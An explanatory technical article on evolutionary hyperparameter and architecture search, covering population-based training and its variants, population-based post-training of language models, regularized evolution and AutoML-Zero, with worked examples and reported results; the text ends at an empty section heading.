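# Evolutionary hyperparameter search and the unexpected strategies it can produce in trained models

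## Training settings, selection and gradient descent

Evolutionary hyperparameter search methods choose the settings under which a machine-learning model trains. They train many variants of a model, compare their scores, keep or copy the best, alter those at random and repeat. Computer scientists have borrowed this idea from biology since the 1960s, along with terms such as population, fitness and mutation. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) applied it to game-playing agents, machine translation and image generation in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) applied it to the later training stages of language models in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. The search keeps variants that score well, regardless of how they do so, and some have behaved in ways that surprised the people running it.

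### Weights, loss and the settings around them

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. For example, a small network might read product reviews and label each one positive or negative. At the start its weights are random and its labels are no better than guesses. Training uses a loss, a number that falls as the network's outputs get closer to the correct labels. Gradient descent calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss and how steeply. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats both steps many thousands of times.

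The size of each step in gradient descent depends on a number called the learning rate. For a network with a single weight w and the loss (w − 3)², the best value of w is 3, and each step multiplies the distance to 3 by (1 − 2 × learning rate). If w starts at 0, ten steps leave it 2.45 away from 3 at a learning rate of 0.01, and 0.32 away at 0.1. At 1.1, every step overshoots by more than the one before, and after ten steps w is about 18.6 away and still getting further from 3. Gradient descent does not adjust the learning rate, so a person or another procedure has to choose it.

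A hyperparameter is any such setting of the training process. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (Bischl, Binder and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes hyperparameters, which are inputs to the learning algorithm, from weights, which are its output. Other examples are the number of training examples per step and the strength of a penalty on large weights. Many researchers also count the architecture, meaning the network's layers, their sizes and operations, and the connections between them. These settings are awkward to search because some are whole numbers or choices from a list, and some exist only when others take certain values (a four-layer network has no fifth-layer size to tune).

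Well-chosen settings can make a simple model nearly as accurate as a more advanced one. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2015 experiment in which Yogatama and colleagues tuned seven settings of logistic regression, a much simpler method than a deep network, on reviews of Amazon electronics. The tuned model labelled 91.56% of reviews correctly, compared with 91.58% and 92.22% for two convolutional neural networks, the more advanced technology of the time.

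### The two loops

Jaderberg and colleagues give a compact statement of the problem. Write θ for the weights and h for the hyperparameters. One gradient step, step(θ | h), turns the current weights into slightly better ones under the settings h, and a whole training run, optimise(θ | h), is a long chain of such steps. The best settings are then

h* = argmax over h of eval(optimise(θ | h))

The inner loop trains the network under the settings h. The outer loop searches over h, scoring each trained network with a function called eval and picking the h with the highest score. For the review network, the inner loop is one run at one learning rate, and the outer loop compares the networks trained at 0.01, 0.1 and 1.1.

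Each full evaluation in the outer loop requires a full training run, which can take days. In the formula, h can also be a schedule with a different value at every step, and the number of possible schedules grows exponentially with the length of training. Practitioners therefore usually hold each setting constant or lower it along a simple curve.

Franceschi and colleagues use the penalty on large weights to show why a single loop of gradient descent fails when it tunes the settings and the weights together. The penalty is meant to stop a model from fitting the quirks of its training examples. If an optimiser minimises the training loss over both the weights and the penalty's strength, it picks the weakest penalty available, whatever the data, which defeats the penalty's purpose. The outer loop therefore needs a different measure, usually performance on validation data, which are examples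 that the inner loop has not trained on.

Gradients can sometimes drive the outer loop too. If evaluation and training are smooth enough, one can differentiate the final score with respect to the hyperparameters. Franceschi and colleagues devote a chapter to these "hypergradients". The technique does not apply directly to discrete choices such as the number of layers, and it requires access to the internals of training, whereas most outer loops need only a score.

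That is why eval need not be differentiable. Suppose eval counts the reviews that the network mislabels. A tiny change to one weight will usually flip no label, so the count doesn't change, its gradient is zero, and gradient descent has no direction to move in. The inner loop has to use a smoother substitute. Bischl and colleagues call this substitute the inner loss and the measure of real interest the outer loss. They note that the inner loss is often chosen because it takes less computation. In their translation experiments, Jaderberg and colleagues trained the weights by gradient descent on an ordinary loss, while the outer loop compared models by BLEU, a standard score of how closely a translation matches a human one. They say only that the two measures "ought to be correlated". When the two measures rank models differently, the outer loop favours whatever raises eval.

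The win rate of a Go program is an extreme example of an eval that differs from a training loss, since no equation connects it to the program's settings. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo*, estimated it by having versions of DeepMind's program play each other. Tuning before the 2016 match against Lee Sedol raised the win rate against the untuned version from 50% to 66.5%. The settings governed how the program searched through moves and divided up its thinking time, so the outer loop ran around play rather than network training. The formula still has the same form, with win rate as eval.

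### How earlier trials shape later ones

Outer loops differ mainly in how they use earlier results. Grid search doesn't use them at all. The researcher lists some values for every setting, and the program tries every combination. The number of combinations grows quickly as settings are added. Before switching methods, Chen and colleagues needed 1,000 games and about 6.7 hours on 400 graphics processors to assess a single value of a single setting. Tuning six settings one at a time, with five values each, would have taken 8.3 days. A full grid over the same values has 15,625 combinations and would take nearly twelve years at that pace.

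Random search draws each combination from a fixed distribution and also ignores the results of earlier trials. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, still found it more efficient than a grid, because often only a few settings matter much. A grid of nine trials over two settings tests three values of each, while nine random trials test nine values of each. Franceschi and colleagues give an example in which three settings matter and the good values fill half of each one's range. Twenty-three random draws then have a 95% chance of including at least one good combination, however many irrelevant settings are also searched. A grid with only two values for each of ten settings would need 1,024 trials.

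Bayesian optimisation uses earlier results to choose each new trial. It fits a fast-to-compute statistical model, the surrogate, to all the scores so far, and uses it to predict a score and an uncertainty for every untried setting. It then tries the setting with the best combination of the two, so the search alternates between refining good regions and checking unknown ones. With a surrogate fitted to the review network's runs at 0.01, 0.1 and 1.1, the search would probably try a value near 0.1 next. Chen and colleagues needed only 50 games per candidate because their surrogate took the noise in each result into account. They also found that the best settings depended on one another so strongly that hand-tuning one setting at a time could not have reached them. The drawback is that each new proposal has to wait for earlier results, which makes the search slow when every result requires a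 long training run.

Evolutionary search uses the candidates that scored well as starting points for new ones, usually without building a model of which settings are good. Many candidates can train in parallel, and the method can handle discrete settings and erratic scores. Franceschi and colleagues also list its drawbacks: population methods lack theoretical guarantees, need a lot of computing power, and leave many design choices to the user, such as how large a random change should be.

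### The vocabulary of evolutionary search

Suppose eight copies of the review network start training at eight learning rates between 0.001 and 1. They form a population, the set of candidates that train and compete together. After a while, the outer loop scores each network on validation reviews, and this score is its fitness. In the selection step, two copies of the best network, which trained at 0.1, replace the two worst. Mutation then randomly changes the copies' settings. Multiplying by the factors Jaderberg and colleagues used, 0.8 and 1.2, might change their learning rates to 0.08 and 0.12. Some methods add crossover, which mixes the settings of two parents. Then the next round begins.

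In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, a language model earns a reward for each answer, and that reward drives the gradient updates. Fitness is a separate score for each checkpoint (a saved state of the model), used only to compare checkpoints. Fitness scores can be quite noisy. For one set of puzzles, they trained on 161,213 problems but computed fitness on 229. If a model solves half of such puzzles, the standard error on 229 problems is about 3.3 percentage points, so a slightly higher score may be due to chance. Xu and colleagues therefore replace a model only when it falls behind the best by more than a set margin.

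*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) models the whole process mathematically. For a very large population, it tracks the density of candidates across the space of possible weights and settings. Gradient training changes that density on one time scale, while selection and mutation change it on another.

### What exactly evolves

People use "evolution" for several procedures that have different consequences. In the example above, the settings evolve while gradient descent trains the weights. Population-based training also works this way, but partway through training it replaces weak models' weights with copies of strong models' weights, so selection acts on the weights too. Every change to the copied weights still came from gradient descent.

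Evolution can also act directly on the weights instead of the training settings. Evolution strategies, for instance, score many randomly perturbed copies of a network and shift the weights towards the better ones, without calculating gradients through the network. Random variation and selection then produce the weights that encode the model's behaviour, with no need for an inner training loop.

A search can also evolve the architecture or the learning rule. Mutation then adds a layer, reroutes a connection or rewrites part of the program that does the training. Franceschi and colleagues cite work that evolved entire machine-learning algorithms this way. Each candidate's weights typically still come from training, but the search has altered that training.

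Xu and colleagues distinguish their method from two other related approaches. Some systems evolve the prompt or the software around a language model without changing its weights. Others give the experimental results to a language-model agent, which decides what to change next. A headline about a discovery made by evolution could refer to any of these methods.

### Emergent strategies and their causes

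Here, an emergent strategy is a behaviour that nobody specified, that the starting model lacked, and that improves the score. This excludes tricks that the designers wrote into the reward and random quirks that do not affect the score. It also excludes an unplanned learning-rate schedule, which is a feature of the training and not something the model does. It is easy to check that the starting model lacked a behaviour if its weights were random. This is much harder with a pretrained language model, which may already use a given tactic now and then, so further training could merely make the tactic common. The designers may or may not welcome a behaviour that meets this definition.

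Even a clear pass leaves open where the strategy came from. The candidates are the outer loop, the inner loop, and the environment, including any opponents in it. One result from Jaderberg and colleagues shows how tangled this gets. Their agents had to find a goal in a maze and remember where it was. Over the course of training, the outer loop gradually increased the number of steps over which each gradient calculation ran. That let the agents learn to use their network's memory, and they reached superhuman scores. The outer loop supplied the longer window and gradient descent trained the memory, in a maze that rewarded remembering. (Whether this counts as emergent is debatable, given that the designers chose a level that requires memory.)

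Controlled comparisons can partly separate the causes. Xu and colleagues compared a population of eight with eight independent runs given the same computing budget. This is a fair comparison because the best of eight runs will tend to beat a single run even without selection during training. Jaderberg and colleagues also tested their method with parts switched off. Copying weights without tuning the settings helped somewhat, but the full combination did best. When they fixed the settings from the start at the population's final values, the results fell short of the full method, so much of the benefit came from changing the settings during training.

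The gain from training a population may even be unrelated to hyperparameters. In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) ran populations on simulated control tasks without tuning any settings, and performance still improved considerably. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, depends heavily on chance, and selection spread the weights of the lucky runs through the population. In the same way, the outer loop can spread a strategy that one agent found by chance to the whole population, without having helped to find it.

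Training a single model by ordinary gradient descent in the same environment, against the same opponents, would test how much the environment contributes to a strategy. If the strategy still appears, the population was not necessary for it. All the comparisons above measured scores, but two models can reach similar scores through different behaviour. Attributing a strategy to the environment or the population requires counting how often it appears under each condition.

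## Population-based training

Population-based training (PBT) tunes a model's hyperparameters while the model trains. It trains a group of models in parallel, repeatedly compares them, and replaces weak ones with copies of strong ones. One round of training therefore produces both the final weights and a schedule of hyperparameters. Researchers have used PBT mostly in reinforcement learning, including for agents that reached human-level play in Quake III Capture the Flag, and more recently on language models.

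### One cycle of the algorithm

Jaderberg and colleagues call each member of the population a worker. A worker holds one network's weights θ, its settings h and its latest score, and it repeats five operations:

1. *step* updates θ once by gradient descent under the settings h.
2. *eval* scores the current network. For game-playing agents, the score was the average reward over the last ten episodes.
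3. *ready* checks whether the worker has trained for long enough since its last change of settings. The translation models became ready every 2,000 steps out of 400,000.
4. *exploit* compares the worker with others in the population and, if it has fallen behind, replaces its weights and settings with those of a better worker.
5. *explore* randomly alters the copied settings, and training resumes from there.

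In the Atari experiments, the exploit step used truncation selection, in which a worker ranked in the bottom 20% of the 80 workers copied a random worker from the top 20%. The explore step then multiplied each copied setting by either 0.8 or 1.2. In the translation experiments, a worker instead picked one other worker at random and copied it only if that worker's score was higher by a statistically significant margin.

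Each worker saves its weights and score to shared storage and reads the other workers' files when it is ready, so no worker has to wait for another. The search takes about as long as one training run, but it needs enough hardware to run every worker at once.

A copied network keeps everything it has learned, and its new hyperparameters affect only later training. In *Generalized Population-Based Training for Hyperparameter Optimization in Reinforcement Learning*, Bai and Cheng (2024) describe this as Lamarckian evolution, after the idea that offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life. A new setting therefore only has to suit the network's current stage of training. The final model comes from a lineage of training steps, copies and mutations that may have passed through several workers.

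### A toy problem with two workers

Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate the effect of copying with a problem small enough to follow by hand. The score to maximise is

Q = 1.2 − (a² + b²)

which peaks at 1.2 when a and b are both 0. Two workers start at a = b = 0.9, where Q is −0.42. Neither has access to the gradient of Q. Each climbs a substitute instead, 1.2 − (h₀a² + h₁b²), with h = (1, 0) for the first worker and h = (0, 1) for the second. Gradient steps in the first worker therefore change only a, and those in the second change only b. The value of Q is still available as a score, so it can serve as eval.

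If each worker trains on its own, the first ends near (0, 0.9), where Q = 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39, and the second ends near (0.9, 0) with the same score. Further training doesn't improve either score.

Now suppose the weaker worker copies the stronger one's position every four steps but keeps its own h. If each step shrinks the coordinate in question by a fifth, after four steps the workers are at (0.37, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.37), with Q at 0.25 for both. If the tie goes to the first worker, the second moves to (0.37, 0.9), keeps lowering b, and four steps later reaches (0.37, 0.37). Q is then 0.93, more than twice what either could reach alone. The first worker has by then only reached (0.15, 0.9), so it copies the second. By step sixteen the better worker is at (0.15, 0.15), where Q is 1.15.

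In the version that Jaderberg and colleagues ran, a worker that copied another also made small random changes to its own hyperparameters. They switched off each part in turn and found that copying produced most of the improvement, while the random changes added a little.

In this example, Q was used only to compare the workers, not in any gradient step. The lineage still ended close to the maximum of Q, at a point that neither worker would have reached through its own training. In a real network, the exploit step can similarly favour behaviour that the gradient alone would not have reinforced.

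### The 2017 results

Jaderberg and colleagues compared PBT with equally large groups of workers that trained independently. The game scores below are percentages of a human player's score. The Inception score uses an image classifier to rate generated images.

| Task | Workers | Independent training | PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 three-dimensional levels | 40 | 93% | 106% |
| Atari, 4 games | 80 | 147% | 181% |
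| StarCraft II, 6 small tasks | 30 | 36% | 39% |
| English–German translation, test BLEU | 32 | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Image generation, Inception score | 45 | 6.45 | 6.89 |

The translation gain looks small, but people had already tuned the baseline's settings by hand and with Bayesian optimisation. All of these models are tiny by today's standards (the translation network had 65 million weights), so the results are now useful mainly as evidence about the method.

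The gains were also uneven. In DeepMind Lab, PBT scored higher on 12 of the 15 levels, tied on one and did slightly worse on two. Small populations were unreliable. On the Atari game Amidar, PBT with ten workers averaged 1,511 points, against 1,742 for independent training. With 80 workers, it averaged 3,018 against 2,055. Jaderberg and colleagues say that PBT gets stuck when the population has too little variety, and they recommend at least 20 workers.

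For image generation, "Population Based Training of Neural Networks" used scores from one image classifier to select models in the outer loop and reported scores from a different one. The paper notes that selecting directly on the reported score could have fitted the models to that measure. The same precaution is relevant to any search of this kind.

### Schedules and ablations

Tracing the final translation model's lineage backwards reveals its training schedule. The learning rate started small, jumped by a factor of about a thousand and then decayed roughly exponentially. This resembles the unusual schedule that researchers had worked out by hand for this type of network. The dropout rate, the share of units that training switches off at random, rose almost tenfold, fell back to its starting value and then slowly climbed to about ten times that value. Jaderberg and colleagues say that schedules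 like this lie outside the range that human experts consider.

The changes in a hyperparameter during training may not all be useful. When a worker wins a comparison, all of its settings spread together, including any that had nothing to do with the win. A setting with little effect on the score could therefore change a lot by chance. Testing whether the dropout schedule helped would require repeating it in new training runs.

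Ablations in DeepMind Lab, with 20 workers on four levels, give a rough idea of which parts of PBT matter. Averaged across the four levels, independent training scored 57.5 and full PBT scored 68.4. Copying only the weights scored 55.3, beating independent training on two levels and losing on the other two, so its benefit was less consistent than the experiment's overall summary suggests. Copying and mutating only the settings scored only 43.4, plausibly because settings that suit a well-trained network can be wrong for a less trained one.

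The family trees of the Atari and image-generation runs show that every member of the final population descended from the same initial network. Several branches survived for a long time, but copying one network over another can eliminate an original line and never add one, so eventually only one line remained. Because the final members share an ancestor, agreement among them is not equivalent to agreement among independent runs.

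### Why early winners can lose the run

The exploit step is greedy, meaning that it always takes the best immediate option. It acts on the current score, and a change that raises that score can spoil the rest of training. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) illustrates the problem with the learning rate.

At a high learning rate, the network explores possible weights quickly but keeps overshooting good regions. If the rate drops, the weights settle and accuracy rises almost at once, but training can then make only small adjustments. Good hand-written schedules therefore keep the rate high for a large part of training before cutting it.

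Suppose worker A cuts its learning rate early and scores 60% at the next comparison, while worker B keeps a high rate and scores 55%. B might have finished at 76% and A at 71%, but the exploit step overwrites B with a copy of A. Later mutations can raise the rate again, but this lowers a worker's accuracy at first, and the next comparison tends to eliminate it. The learning rate therefore falls across the population and tends not to recover.

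Dalibard and Jaderberg tested PBT on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs. They ran PBT with 50 workers, traced the learning-rate schedule behind the best network, and trained a new network from scratch on that schedule. The new network labelled 71.69% of test images correctly on average, compared with 76.60% for a well-known hand-written schedule. Since the replayed schedule did about as well as the original PBT networks (70.91%), the poor result came from the schedule and not from bad luck in one lineage.

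### Judging a network by how fast it improves

As a remedy, FIRE PBT divides the workers into sub-populations. One still selects greedily on current accuracy. The others, its "parents", are scored on how quickly their weights improve once training switches to the settings of the next sub-population in the chain.

Extra workers called evaluators measure this. An evaluator copies the weights of a parent network and trains them for a while with the best settings in the child sub-population. In the example above, it would train worker B's weights at worker A's low learning rate. The method then compares the learning curves of the evaluator and the child network whose settings it copied, starting from the point where both reach the same accuracy, so that neither benefits from a head start. If the evaluator is clearly improving faster, the child copies its weights. The final network has trained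 under the settings of each sub-population in turn, which produces a schedule where the learning rate stays high for a long time and declines later.

As Dalibard and Jaderberg acknowledge, FIRE PBT assumes that if two networks perform about equally and train with similar settings, the one improving faster will end up better. This seems to have held on ImageNet. Replaying schedules that FIRE PBT found with 50 workers gave 76.51% accuracy, about the same as the hand-written schedule. Schedules found with 22 workers gave 76.04%, still far above ordinary PBT with 50. On two simulated walking tasks, with three experiments per method, FIRE PBT learned faster and reached higher final performance than both PBT and random search.

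Matching a good hand-written schedule is less impressive when one already exists, and each 50-worker ImageNet experiment used about 50 times as much compute as a single training run. The method would be more useful on a new problem with no established schedule.

### Selecting at several speeds

Doulazmi and colleagues consider the assumption about improvement rates a strong one. They argue that the best guide to long-term performance is long-term performance itself, so some agents should train for longer between comparisons. Their Multiple-Frequencies PBT (MF-PBT) splits 32 agents into four groups of eight. The fastest group goes through selection every million training steps, and the other three every 10, 25 and 50 million.

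Agents can also migrate between groups, under different rules in each direction. If an agent from a slower group outperforms one in a faster group, the faster group copies that agent's weights and hyperparameters, because its own search has probably been greedy. If the faster agent is ahead, the slower group copies only the weights, to avoid inheriting a learning rate that may have dropped too soon.

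They tested this on five simulated bodies that learn to move, with seven random seeds per experiment. Ordinary PBT beat random search on three of the five tasks after 50 million steps but trailed it on four after a billion. On Walker2D, a two-legged figure, PBT scored 3,822 at 50 million steps and 3,870 at a billion, so the last 95% of training added almost nothing. Random search reached 7,005 and MF-PBT 9,545. On Humanoid, the billion-step scores were 16,171 for PBT, 17,713 for random search and 23,793 for MF-PBT.

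In Humanoid, a greedy population can also get stuck on running on one leg, which earns a fairly good reward. An agent that starts to change this gait loses reward before it gains any. In one PBT run, the learning rate collapsed and progress stopped after 340 million of 3 billion steps.

Besides the learning rate, weight copying can also hurt PBT's performance. When Doulazmi and colleagues kept every setting fixed and let PBT copy only weights, it still fell behind independent runs on some tasks. Repeated copying had filled the population with near-identical agents, all close to the same mediocre solution. Adding agents did not reliably help, and on Humanoid, PBT did worse with 64 agents than with 32.

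Choosing new settings with a model instead of at random doesn't remove the problem either. In *Tuning Mixed Input Hyperparameters on the Fly for Efficient Population Based AutoRL*, Parker-Holder, Desai and colleagues (2021) worked on a variant of PBT that replaces random mutation with a statistical model of which settings have recently raised the score. The variant is meant to work with small populations, since random mutation needs many workers to find good values. Doulazmi and colleagues ran an earlier form of it with populations of 32, larger than those it was designed for, and it too fell behind random search over long runs. The model improves the choice of new settings, but selection still depends on short-term results.

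Bai and Cheng are concerned about "late bloomers", agents that would have done well with more time. In their version of PBT, agents are paired at random, and the loser in each pair adjusts its settings using the difference between the two. A moderately good agent survives if it is paired with a weaker one, which keeps more variety in the population. They report better results than PBT on a range of simulated control tasks.

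Selecting less often may be a simpler, partial fix. In tests by Doulazmi and colleagues, most versions of ordinary PBT with slower selection beat random search, but the best interval between comparisons differed from task to task. The interval is thus a hyperparameter of the outer loop that somebody still has to choose. MF-PBT uses four intervals to avoid relying on a single choice. Nobody seems to have compared it directly with FIRE PBT, which has no public implementation.

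### Eight language models in parallel

Xu and colleagues applied the method to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker decides whether a language model's answer earns a reward. Their Population-Based Post-Training (PBPT) trains eight copies, called learners, of one pretrained model. In most experiments, the model was Qwen3.5-4B, which has about four billion weights, and each learner and each independent baseline run used four graphics processors for 66 hours.

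Comparing learners fairly is harder here than in a video game, because the settings change how long a training step takes. A learner that generates sixteen answers per problem needs far more time per update than one that generates four. If the outer loop compared learners after equal numbers of steps, it would favour slower settings. PBPT instead tracks each learner's active running time. When a learner reaches 20 hours, it compares its score with the last score each other learner had recorded by its own 20-hour mark.

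Scores on small validation sets are noisy, so PBPT is also slower to replace a model than the 2017 method. Only the bottom quarter of the population, meaning two learners out of eight, can change at all. What happens to them depends on the gap to the best score and on two thresholds:

- replacement threshold = the larger of the standard deviation of the scores and 5% of the best score
- mutation threshold = the larger of a tenth of that standard deviation and 2% of the best score

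If the best learner scores 80% and the standard deviation is 2 points, the thresholds are 4 points and 1.6 points below the best score. A learner in the bottom quarter that scores 75% copies another learner's weights. One that scores 77% keeps its weights but mutates its settings, and one that scores 79% continues unchanged. The 2017 truncation rule would have overwritten any learner in the bottom fifth, however small its gap from the best.

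When a learner's weights are replaced, the new weights come from one of the current top three or from an earlier checkpoint that scored at least as well as the current best. For each setting, the learner has an equal chance of keeping its own value or taking the donor's. Mutation then changes about one setting in five, multiplying or dividing numerical values by a factor between 1.1 and 1.5. The settings include the learning rate, the number of answers per problem, how often each type of puzzle comes up, and the choice between two reinforcement-learning objectives.

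The most detailed results come from Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles. Xu and colleagues started one run from settings they had tuned by hand and another from deliberately poor but plausible ones, with twice the learning rate and smaller batches. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over the last fifth of training. "Best" and "worst" are the learners with the highest and lowest validation scores.

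| Start | Method | Average | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned settings | Independent runs | 75.40 | 78.00 | 73.03 |
| Tuned settings | PBPT without mutation | 77.73 | 77.76 | 77.54 |
| Tuned settings | PBPT | 77.59 | 78.12 | 77.03 |
| Poor settings | Independent runs | 40.87 | 45.86 | 26.70 |
| Poor settings | PBPT without mutation | 70.07 | 70.47 | 69.68 |
| Poor settings | PBPT | 76.40 | 76.74 | 75.79 |

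From tuned settings, PBPT raised the average almost entirely by improving the weaker learners, and the best model gained 0.12 points. From poor settings, the independent runs improved for a while, then degraded and never recovered, while PBPT ended close to where it would have with good settings. Copying without mutation accounted for about four-fifths of PBPT's advantage from poor settings, perhaps because it let a failing learner restart from a checkpoint that had not degraded. Mutation accounted for the rest, but it made no measurable difference under tuned settings.

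Enigmata left the least room for improvement. On Nemotron, a mixture of mathematics, programming, science questions and instruction following, the average rose from 49.28% to 60.57%, and the best learner's score rose from 56.81% to 62.03%. On AppWorld, where the model writes code to operate simulated phone apps, the average rose from 76.99% to 84.73% on the normal test and from 56.83% to 63.18% on a harder one. But on the harder test, the independent run with the best validation score reached 68.35%, while its PBPT counterpart reached only 64.24% despite the higher average.

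### What the population found

On Enigmata, the population raised the learning rate early and then lowered it, and later in training it generated more answers per problem. This was roughly a move from quick, noisy updates to slower, more precise ones. The lineage of the best checkpoint was much less orderly, switching back and forth between quite different combinations of settings. The population as a whole never settled on one of the two objectives.

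Xu and colleagues used Nemotron to test whether PBPT's benefit came from finding better settings or from copying trained weights. They combined the final population's settings into one fixed configuration, using medians for numbers and majority votes for the rest, and trained eight new independent learners with it. These beat the original hand-tuned baseline but did not match PBPT. The result agrees with the 2017 finding that fixed final settings fall short of full PBT, but it doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because the population had come to prefer different settings late in training and its final values may not suit the beginning. Replaying a whole schedule, as Dalibard and Jaderberg did on ImageNet, would be a better test.

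In another Nemotron experiment, learners that mutated their settings during training but never copied anything from each other averaged 52.19%, about three points above the baseline and more than eight below full PBPT. Changing settings over time was evidently not enough by itself to match full PBPT.

The mutable settings included the evaluation temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are while the outer loop scores it. A learner could therefore gain fitness without any improvement in its weights. When Xu and colleagues fixed the temperature, the Nemotron average dropped from 60.57% to 58.60%, but most of the gain over independent training remained.

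### How far the language-model results reach

The models had four or nine billion weights, which is small for current language models. Xu and colleagues trained them with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adjusts a small set of added ones. Copying may work differently when training can change every weight in a much larger model, but the experiments don't show whether it does.

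Replication is also limited. Only one whole population was repeated, on Nemotron, and it averaged 59.76% against the original 60.57%, which is encouraging. With the nine-billion-weight model on the same tasks, PBPT averaged 63.8% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, compared with 55.0% and 3.4 points for independent runs. The 0.6 is the spread among eight learners that had been copying one another, so it is weak evidence of how much a second population would differ from the first.

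The comparisons also leave out the original 2017 rule, so it is unclear how much the thresholds contribute. The greedy failure that Doulazmi and colleagues documented showed up fully only in long runs, on tasks where PBT had looked competitive after 50 million steps. PBPT was still ahead of independent training when its runs ended, at 66 hours on most tasks and 90 on the longest, but it is not known whether it would stay ahead over a much longer run.

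## Evolving architectures and learning rules

Population-based training changes settings such as the learning rate, but a person still designs the network's layout and writes the rule that updates its weights. Researchers have also tried evolving both. They first have to write the layout or the rule in a form that a program can alter at random and that usually still runs afterwards. The choice of form determines which candidates the search can reach and how many of them perform well.

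### A cell as a small graph

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, evolved networks that classify images. Each network stacks many copies of two small modules, called cells, in a fixed outline. The normal cell keeps the image size and the reduction cell shrinks it. The search changes only what happens inside the cells.

Each cell is a small graph whose two inputs are the outputs of the two cells before it. Each of its five steps takes two of the results available so far, applies an operation to each and adds the outcomes to give a new result that later steps can use. The cell's output combines all the results that no step has used. There are eight operations, including convolutions (filters that slide across the image), pooling (which summarises small patches) and leaving the input unchanged. These choices allow about 3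 × 10²⁹ ways to write down the two cells, though many describe the same network.

A mutation picks one of the two cells, one of its five steps and one half of that step. It then replaces that half's operation or input. For example, a convolution might become a pooling operation. In 5% of cases the mutation changes nothing, and the same layout trains again.

Every new candidate trains by gradient descent for 25 passes through CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its fitness is its accuracy on 5,000 held-out images. A child inherits its parent's architecture but none of its weights. Each experiment trained 20,000 small networks and used 450 graphics processors for about a week. The researchers then enlarged the best architectures and trained them for longer.

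### Removing the oldest candidate

The population holds 100 networks, and the algorithm chooses parents by tournament selection. In each cycle, it draws 25 networks at random, with repeats allowed, then copies and mutates the most accurate one. The usual version deletes the worst network in the draw to make room for the child, but Real and colleagues delete the oldest network in the population, however well it scored.

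The difference matters because training is noisy. Suppose a layout usually reaches 90% accuracy, but one copy happens to reach 92%, the highest in the population. That copy becomes the parent whenever the draw includes it, about 22% of the time. Under the usual rule, this could continue until another network beat it, but the age rule removes it after 100 cycles. Its layout can then survive only through copies and close variants that train from scratch, and most of these will score near 90%. In population-based training, by contrast, a copy inherits the lucky network's weights and so keeps its higher accuracy.

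Real and colleagues describe this explanation as speculation, but they tested it in an artificial search space where noise was the only difficulty. Removing the oldest models worked better there, and it also helped in most of their small-scale image experiments.

The main experiment compared five runs each of evolution, reinforcement learning and random search, using the same code to train the networks. Evolution and reinforcement learning reached similar final accuracy, both higher than random search, but evolution improved faster early on. The best evolved network, AmoebaNet-A, had an error rate of 3.34% on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.41% for the best network from an earlier reinforcement-learning search of the same space.

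The evolved networks also needed less computation than those from reinforcement learning, although fitness measured only accuracy. Real and colleagues suspect that the timing of the search explains this. The machines did not wait for each other, so a network that trained quickly could become a parent sooner. The researchers did not test this explanation, but if it is correct, the search also selected for speed.

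### Learning algorithms from empty programs

The cells above still contain operations that experts invented, and ordinary gradient descent still trains them. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to evolve the whole learning algorithm in *AutoML-Zero*. Each candidate is a program with three functions, all empty at the start. Setup prepares the memory, Predict turns an input into an answer, and Learn updates the memory using the correct answer.

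The researchers allowed 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as multiplication, sines and random draws, but excluded derivatives and every machine-learning concept. A mutation inserts or removes an instruction, changes one of its arguments, or fills a whole function with random instructions. To score a program, the evaluator runs Setup once, alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples, then runs only Predict on validation examples. A program's fitness is its median result over several tasks. The tasks are so small that one processor core can score thousands of programs per second. Selection again uses tournaments and removes the oldest program.

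In an early experiment, a small neural network with random weights labelled the data, and the search could use only the operations that such a network needs. When there was a single task, the winning program contained that network's weights as constants. Fixed constants could not work for 100 tasks with different weights, and the search instead produced a program that learned the weights by backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients through several layers.

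A second experiment dropped those restrictions and used pairs of classes from CIFAR-10. In 13 of 20 runs, the resulting program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of classes that the search had not used. After tuning, the best program reached 84.06% accuracy on test images, compared with 82.22% for the two-layer network and 77.65% for logistic regression. In that program, the search had rediscovered several known techniques, including adding noise to the inputs, multiplying inputs together, scaling gradients to a fixed length and averaging weights over the course of training.

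The weight averaging is odd because it relies on the exact order in which the evaluator calls the program's functions. At the end of Predict, the program replaces its current weights with the sum of all its weights so far. At the start of Learn, it puts the current weights back. During training the two functions alternate, so the swap has no effect. During validation Learn never runs, so the program predicts with the summed weights. The technique is still legitimate, and it improves accuracy.

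Real and colleagues then started from a working neural network and changed the task to see how the algorithm would adapt. They ran each experiment 30 times, along with 30 control runs without the change.

| Change to the task | What evolved | With the change | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 training examples instead of 800 | Random noise inside the network | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 10 passes through the data instead of 100 | A learning rate that falls during training | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
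| Ten classes instead of two | A learning rate calculated from the average of the weights | 24 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The first two are familiar remedies for having little data or little time, although the falling learning rate came from applying an arctangent repeatedly, which is an unusual method. The third was new, and the researchers say they do not know why it appears. It appeared in 24 separate runs, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one lineage.

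Working out what the evolved programs did took considerable effort. The researchers first removed instructions that had no effect. They then looked for pieces of code that recurred across independent runs, deleted them to see if accuracy fell, and inserted them into simpler programs to see if it rose. Some programs also contained lines that worked by coincidence. For example, a program might set its learning rate to the product of a vector with itself because that number happened to suit the search tasks. The number could be quite wrong for other tasks, so a person had to find such lines and replace them with an adjustable constant.

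### Lion and what people learned from it

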